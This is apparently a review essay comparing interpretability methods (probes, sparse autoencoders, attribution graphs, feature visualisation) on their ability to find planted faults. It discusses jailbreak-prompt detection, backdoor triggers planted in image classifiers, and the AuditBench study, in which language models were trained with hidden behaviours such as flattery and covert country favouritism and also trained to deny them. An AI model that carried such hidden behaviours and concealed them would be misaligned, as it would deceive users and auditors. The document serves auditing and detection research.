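Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on about 3,900 from other sources, some with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. It took about 20 autoencoder features, rather than one, to fit the training data, and these did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat text closed only about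 half the gap. Based on these and other negative results, the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The two studies share some researchers, so they aren't fully independent, but their results agree across very different tasks. Their implications for the features themselves are less clear. In a discussion of the post, Sam Marks objected that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because the test measures whether using few concepts helps a classifier generalise. He thinks it would be fairer for a person to read the features and remove the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to rank features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks with altered data, much less than the autoencoder had lost.

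Features did help both teams find faults in their data. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on full stops. The AI texts in that dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Smith and colleagues found similar formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. However, Kantamneni and colleagues later found the full-stop pattern without a sparse autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of text and looking at its top examples.

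Newer autoencoders have not clearly changed this. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new training objective on 113 labelled tasks and found no improvement in how well a few features predicted the labels. However, it compared only one pair of autoencoders on a small model.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines feature displays with attribution in attribution graphs for language models. Most nodes represent a feature active at one token of a particular prompt, and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another.

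The features come from a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few features from a large dictionary, so it can stand in for the MLP. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and fix the attention proportions at the values it used.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and add an error term for whatever they miss. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model for this prompt.
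3. Compute each arrow as *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activation of the earlier feature and *w* is the strength of its connection to the later one.
4. Remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features from their displays, and group those that play the same part.

The formula in step 3 is activation times gradient, which was only an approximation in InceptionV1 but is exact here, because fixing the attention and replacing the MLPs leaves only additions and multiplications by constants between one feature and the next. If two features with activations of 3 and 2 have connections of 2 and −1 to a third, their arrows are 6 and −2, and the third feature receives a total of 4 from them.

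When an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features for producing the right initial in the right position, and these led to a feature for "DAG". Three separate features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers grouped them.

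To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59, researchers plotted a feature's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, with one number along each axis. Diagonal stripes mean that the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid of dots means that it depends on the last digits. The attribution graph had one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size.

The researchers then tested the graph by reversing the sign of some features in the model. When they did this to the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. Doing the same to the 9 in 59 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits, but in both cases the last digit changed and the tens digit stayed the same, which supports the idea of separate paths.

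The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 2, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Without them, and with attention running normally, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another. "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, perhaps because it mainly affects attention. The intervention tests also kept attention fixed, so they couldn't reveal this kind of mistake. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention in terms of pairs of features.

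Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs and a website on Neuronpedia for exploring them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary MLP neurons can serve as the graphs' nodes, which avoids training a transcoder and the errors it introduces.

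Reading a graph is still slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the nodes. The results are already useful, according to the paper, but it tested one model on 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores the arrows and each feature's position.

Researchers have also applied the approach to image models. Kim, Han and Kwak connect features between the layers of image classifiers, and *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in image generators. To correct a colour bias in one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, *DifFRACT* used its graph to choose which features to change. This corrected the bias more often and destroyed the object less often than choosing features because they fired together, but it still destroyed a third of the objects.

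*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) combines all three methods by building an attribution graph that ends at a linear probe instead of an output token. For a probe that detects harmful requests, the graph could show which earlier features made the requests detectable, and displays could show what those features respond to. It would still take a separate test to find out whether the model then uses that information.

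## Look for an unknown fault: how the methods compare

People often inspect a network because they suspect a fault but don't know what it is. An activation atlas can reveal a fault nobody was looking for, such as InceptionV1 labelling a grey whale as a shark when a baseball is added to the photo. But this one example doesn't show how often atlases miss faults, because nobody has a full list of InceptionV1's weaknesses.

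Researchers can get around this problem by training a network to have a particular fault, confirming that the fault is present, and testing whether a method reveals it. Because they know the right answer, they can count misses and false alarms as well as successes.

### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

Suppose a network estimates children's bone age from X-rays of their hands, and has learned to treat one hospital's tag as a sign of a young child. An engineer who suspects the tag can paste it onto other X-rays and see whether the estimate changes, or train a concept vector for the tag.

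An engineer who has never thought of the tag can't label it for a probe. If none of the available X-rays contains the tag, heat maps and top examples can't show it either. Synthesis looks more promising because an optimiser could draw the tag without any examples. How much the user already knew therefore matters when judging each result below.

### Twelve planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, or backdoors, which are learned links between a trigger and a wrong answer, in a ResNet-50. They did this by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images, such as one in 3,000 for the patch triggers. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

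| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted patch | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The test gave attribution an advantage by applying 16 methods to photographs that already contained a patch. It measured how well each method's map matched the patch's location, with a simple edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, modestly beat it on average.

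That is a poor result for such an easy task, but even a faithful map would score lower if the network recognised the smiley by its mouth alone.

The researchers then tested nine synthesis methods, none of which had access to images with the triggers. Each method made 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on that method's objective. They recruited 1,000 people and split them into ten groups, one for each method and one that saw pictures from all nine. For every trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

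No single method reached 50% on average, and none worked for the style triggers. The group that saw everything did best, but not by a significant margin. Most of the strongest individual methods came from research on fooling networks and optimise a patch until it causes the mistake. Visualising the target class by adjusting waves, as in the 2017 recipe, was among the least successful methods, but doing so by adjusting a small image-generating network was among the best, so the choice of prior mattered a great deal.

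Participants did worse with pictures of inner neurons than with pictures of the target output. Casper and colleagues say this is likely because a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and because pictures of several neurons include many features unrelated to the trigger.

The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They ran ordinary photographs through the network, doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target class's score most. A neuron that responds only to smiley faces would have an activation near zero on most of these photographs, so doubling it would have almost no effect. The procedure therefore favoured neurons that detect normal evidence for a bullfrog. Choosing neurons by the weight of their connection to "bullfrog" might have worked better.

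The researchers acknowledge that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice test are only one way to measure a method's value. Networks also tend to learn trojans very strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find. The eight options made the test easier too, since someone can pick out "fork" from a list without being able to name it from the pictures alone.

### A concept vector against synthesised pictures

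The same network had four more trojans that the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports what entrants guessed when they knew only the wrong answer each trigger caused. The competition is probably the closest thing to a direct comparison between concept vectors and synthesis on the same faults.

| Method | Trigger for "lawn mower" | Trigger for "drum" | Trigger for "coho salmon" | Trigger for "punching bag" |
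|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | *Spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | *Potted plant* |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

TextCAVs creates a concept vector from a word instead of a set of example images. It trains a linear layer to convert CLIP's vectors into the network's activation space, then measures how sensitive a class is to each word's vector, as TCAV does. Because adding a concept takes almost no extra work, TextCAVs could test a long list of words suggested by a language model. It then ranked the words by how much more they affected the altered network than an ordinary one.

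This largely removes the need to think of the cue first, provided the cue is on the list and has a name. But the ranking needs a clean network for comparison. Someone investigating a natural fault may not have one, since a second network trained on the same photographs would probably learn the same shortcut. RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to make patches that cause the mistake, also used a clean network. It beat the previous best score of 49% on the original 12 trojans.

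Prototype Generation, the closest of the five to ordinary feature visualisation, synthesises varied images for the target class under a weak prior. Its developers found that the normal features of a class tended to crowd out the trigger, and they doubt the method would be practical for finding trojans on a large scale.

Four trojans are too few to rank methods that differ by a single guess. A guess scored as wrong may also identify a real fault that nobody planted. For example, SNAFUE, the 2022 program that automates copy/paste attacks, suggested boxing gloves for "punching bag". The network may well associate the two, because they appear together in real photographs, but only planted faults count in this kind of test.

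### Tell people about the cue, or don't

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included knowledge of the fault as a factor in their experiment. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the training images for a single class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

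To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the network had placed in other classes and recorded how often its answer changed to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

The researchers compared four gradient methods, TCAV and influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction. When they supplied images with the tag or the stripes, the gradient maps highlighted these features, but they also did so for normal networks. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map of the tag when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't, so a user could not have told the faulty network from the normal one.

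TCAV was less prone to false alarms. When the researchers tested specifically for the tag, the stripes and the blur, it detected the first two but not the blur. If they tested only other concepts, they could not identify the fault from the scores.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. Some learned in advance that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median ratings, including those for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a photograph.

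| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who weren't told about the cue did not conclusively reject the faulty network with any method. Among those who were told, only TCAV users rejected it. This may be because TCAV gives a named concept its own score, while viewers of a heat map have to judge how much a highlighted area matters.

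With no warning of a fault, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 and the normal one a median of 4, so the explanations seem to have made them a little more careful. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a reviewer who gives a dangerous network that rating has not caught the fault.

### Information that people don't notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the automatic measures in the earlier study are hard to interpret. For example, one measure compares the maps from a faulty and a normal network on images without the cue. High similarity is meant to indicate that the fault will go unnoticed. When Cardozo and colleagues applied this measure to artificial heat maps, it gave 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for pure noise.

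The researchers replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then generated explanations for all of them. They trained the classifier on the explanations from 140 networks and tested it on those from the other 60. The method's score is the classifier's accuracy at recognising the faulty networks, where guessing would give 50%.

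| Method | Flat shapes | Coloured 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training examples | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concept extraction | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

The maps for the 3D shapes revealed the faulty networks almost every time, even on images from other classes that didn't contain the cue. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used.

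This shows that explanations can contain more information than people get out of them, but it is weak evidence that the methods can find *unknown* cues. The classifier had 70 labelled examples of networks with the fault it was looking for, which is far more help than an engineer would have. It is effectively a probe trained on explanations, and information that a probe can decode isn't necessarily visible to a user. A more relevant test would train the classifier on networks that rely on one cue and test it on networks that rely on another.

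### Compare abnormal networks with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tried a wider range of faults. They collected 24 abnormal ResNet-50s and 12 normal ones that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They then asked whether an abnormal network's visualisations looked unusual compared with those of the normal networks:

anomaly score = average distance to the normal networks' pictures / average distance between the normal networks' pictures

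The distance measure is designed to match how different two images look to people. If a network's picture is on average 0.6 from the normal ones, and the normal ones are 0.4 from one another, the score is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A method detected a network if the network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of each of the 12 normal networks.

They tested four attribution methods and one kind of feature visualisation, the caricature, which is an image synthesised to match a layer's activations for a whole photograph. It resembles an activation grid drawn as a single picture. The table shows how many networks each method detected. Guided Grad-CAM had the same results as Grad-CAM.

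| What was abnormal | Networks | Guided Backprop | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training on stylised images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| A backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A spurious cue (the class number in a corner) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| No training images for one class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
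| Blurred faces in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods did well on the first three rows, but most of those networks also had lower accuracy, which an ordinary test would reveal. They did much worse on the subtler faults. Caricatures detected every backdoor but only one of the four networks with a spurious cue, while integrated gradients did almost the opposite. Someone who used only one of these two methods would have missed most faults of one type.

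The zeros for missing classes are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50 random photographs would include one from the missing class only about 5% of the time. A second test avoided this problem by checking whether the anomaly score was higher for images that the fault affects than for other images. The results for missing classes were still close to chance, which is better evidence that the methods can't detect this fault.

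For backdoors, attribution methods scored nearly perfectly on this second test, but Casper and colleagues found that such methods struggled to beat an edge detector. The two results are compatible because a map can change noticeably when a trigger appears without matching the trigger's outline, and Denain and Steinhardt had 12 normal networks as a reference for what each map should have looked like.

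The researchers deliberately made their tests easy, so they put more weight on the failures than on the successes. Real networks differ in much more than their random starting numbers, and half of the backdoors involved altering 30% to 50% of the training data.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These studies used older convolutional networks and mostly older explanation methods. The largest recent test of the same kind, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used language models. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

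The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the suspect model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a separate model to write many varied openings of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Tools that look inside the model did less well. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted words, gave much benefit on any type of model. Steering the suspect model's activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

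This result is discouraging for feature displays, but the sparse autoencoder tool was at a disadvantage because it showed features from 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only in particular situations may not have been active in any of them. A stronger investigator might also have learned more from the same displays.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the investigator then failed to use. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the useful evidence from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The same kind of problem occurred with the heat maps that a classifier could interpret but people couldn't.

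Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing it were easier to investigate than models trained on examples of it. *Would this change your answer* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones. The same caveat applies to the examples with smiley faces and hospital tags.

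Recent studies of image networks have mostly improved the design of the test. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) pasted a coloured patch onto between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a training set, in 17 levels. It then measured how often the networks mistook a ship with the patch for a dog. This design lets researchers find the weakest reliance on a cue that a method still detects, instead of testing only networks that rely on the cue almost completely.

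*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) plants a coloured square, a particular background or a colour cast over the whole image. The colour cast is a useful test of heat maps because they show *where* something is, and the cast has no specific location. The blur and style triggers in the earlier studies also cover large areas, and they were the hardest faults to find.

### What practitioners do with the displays

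The evidence on data scientists is not reassuring, though they might be expected to do better than the general public. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average.

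Each participant used one of two popular tools, either SHAP or one that displayed a model simple enough to plot as a separate curve for each feature. They noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the questions pointed them to the relevant features and any expression of confusion counted as noticing. Only four spotted the strange result for 38-year-olds. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

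They were still confident, rating their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted a tool because it was popular, and several used the charts to explain away odd results instead of investigating them.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention suspicions about it. About two thirds of all participants considered the model ready to deploy.

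The study used tabular data, and neither tool shows hidden layers. But pictures of neurons are harder to read than bar charts, so there is little reason to expect people to be more careful with them.

A misleading display can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers. Some of them saw heat maps that marked only the visually striking parts of each image and had nothing to do with the classifier. They made worse predictions than people who saw no explanation.

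Practitioners seem to want such tools. Data scientists who tried *Gamut*, an interactive display for simple models, asked to use it in their own work. They had different reasons for interpreting a model, and often had to balance a simple explanation against a complete one. But demand for a tool is weak evidence that it finds faults, because Kaur and colleagues' participants put a lot of trust in tools they misread.

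### An applied case: counting bacterial colonies

In ordinary work nobody has planted the fault, so there is no known answer to check the diagnosis against. Zheng and colleagues studied one such case, a network that sorts images of bacterial colony clusters by the number of colonies, from one to six, with another class for bubbles and dirt. Its F1 score is 0.96 on single colonies but only 0.43 on clusters of four.

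The researchers judged that neither the feature visualisations nor the class activation maps explained the predictions. A few channels in the first layer seemed to respond to textures, and one in the last convolutional layer responded to red blobs. Pictures of 16 more channels in the appendix were no clearer. The activation maps showed roughly where the colonies were, but not why the network predicted four instead of five. Grad-CAM often missed the colony, while a variant called Eigen-CAM located it best.

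The diagnosis came from two much simpler displays. A table of the network's mistakes showed that it mostly confused neighbouring colony counts, such as four and five, instead of answering "one", the most common class. A two-dimensional plot of the final layer's outputs showed separate clusters for one colony, two colonies and dirt, while the classes from three to six overlapped.

Zheng and colleagues then retrained the network with equal numbers of images in every class. If the shortage of large clusters had been the main problem, this should have raised the overall F1 score, but the score fell from 0.82 to 0.76. They took this as support for the view that the clusters' similarity was to blame.

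That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Balancing the classes meant discarding more than three quarters of the training images, which could have hidden any benefit of doing so. The plot also adds little to the table of mistakes, since a network that confuses two classes will give them similar outputs. Asking two experts to count the same clusters separately would have been more informative. If they also disagreed about fours and fives, the problem would probably be the images.

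### Comparisons that nobody seems to have run

None of these planted-fault studies tested an activation atlas. No published experiment seems to have had one group look for a fault with an atlas and another look for the same fault with probes. Activation grids and displays of sparse autoencoder features are also untested on planted faults in image classifiers. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues gave their participants top examples, the simplest display.

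*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) includes a user study that comes close to comparing pictures with named concepts. Participants mark the spurious concepts in two networks, seeing each concept's top ten image patches for one network and words for the other. Because both the network and the display change, either could explain a difference in success.

A fair comparison would use the same networks throughout. For example, researchers could plant a different cue in each of ten networks, with some cues much weaker than others, and leave another ten normal. They could then give several groups of engineers an hour per network and ask them to write down any fault they found, without a list of options:

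- One group would have an atlas of each network, with real photographs for every cell.
- One would have probes and concept vectors for several thousand named concepts, including only some of the planted cues.
- One would have attribution maps for any photograph they chose.
- One would have only the network and a large collection of photographs.

Testing the normal networks would reveal false alarms. The group with no special tools is essential because in *AuditBench* an investigator did better without such tools than with some of them.
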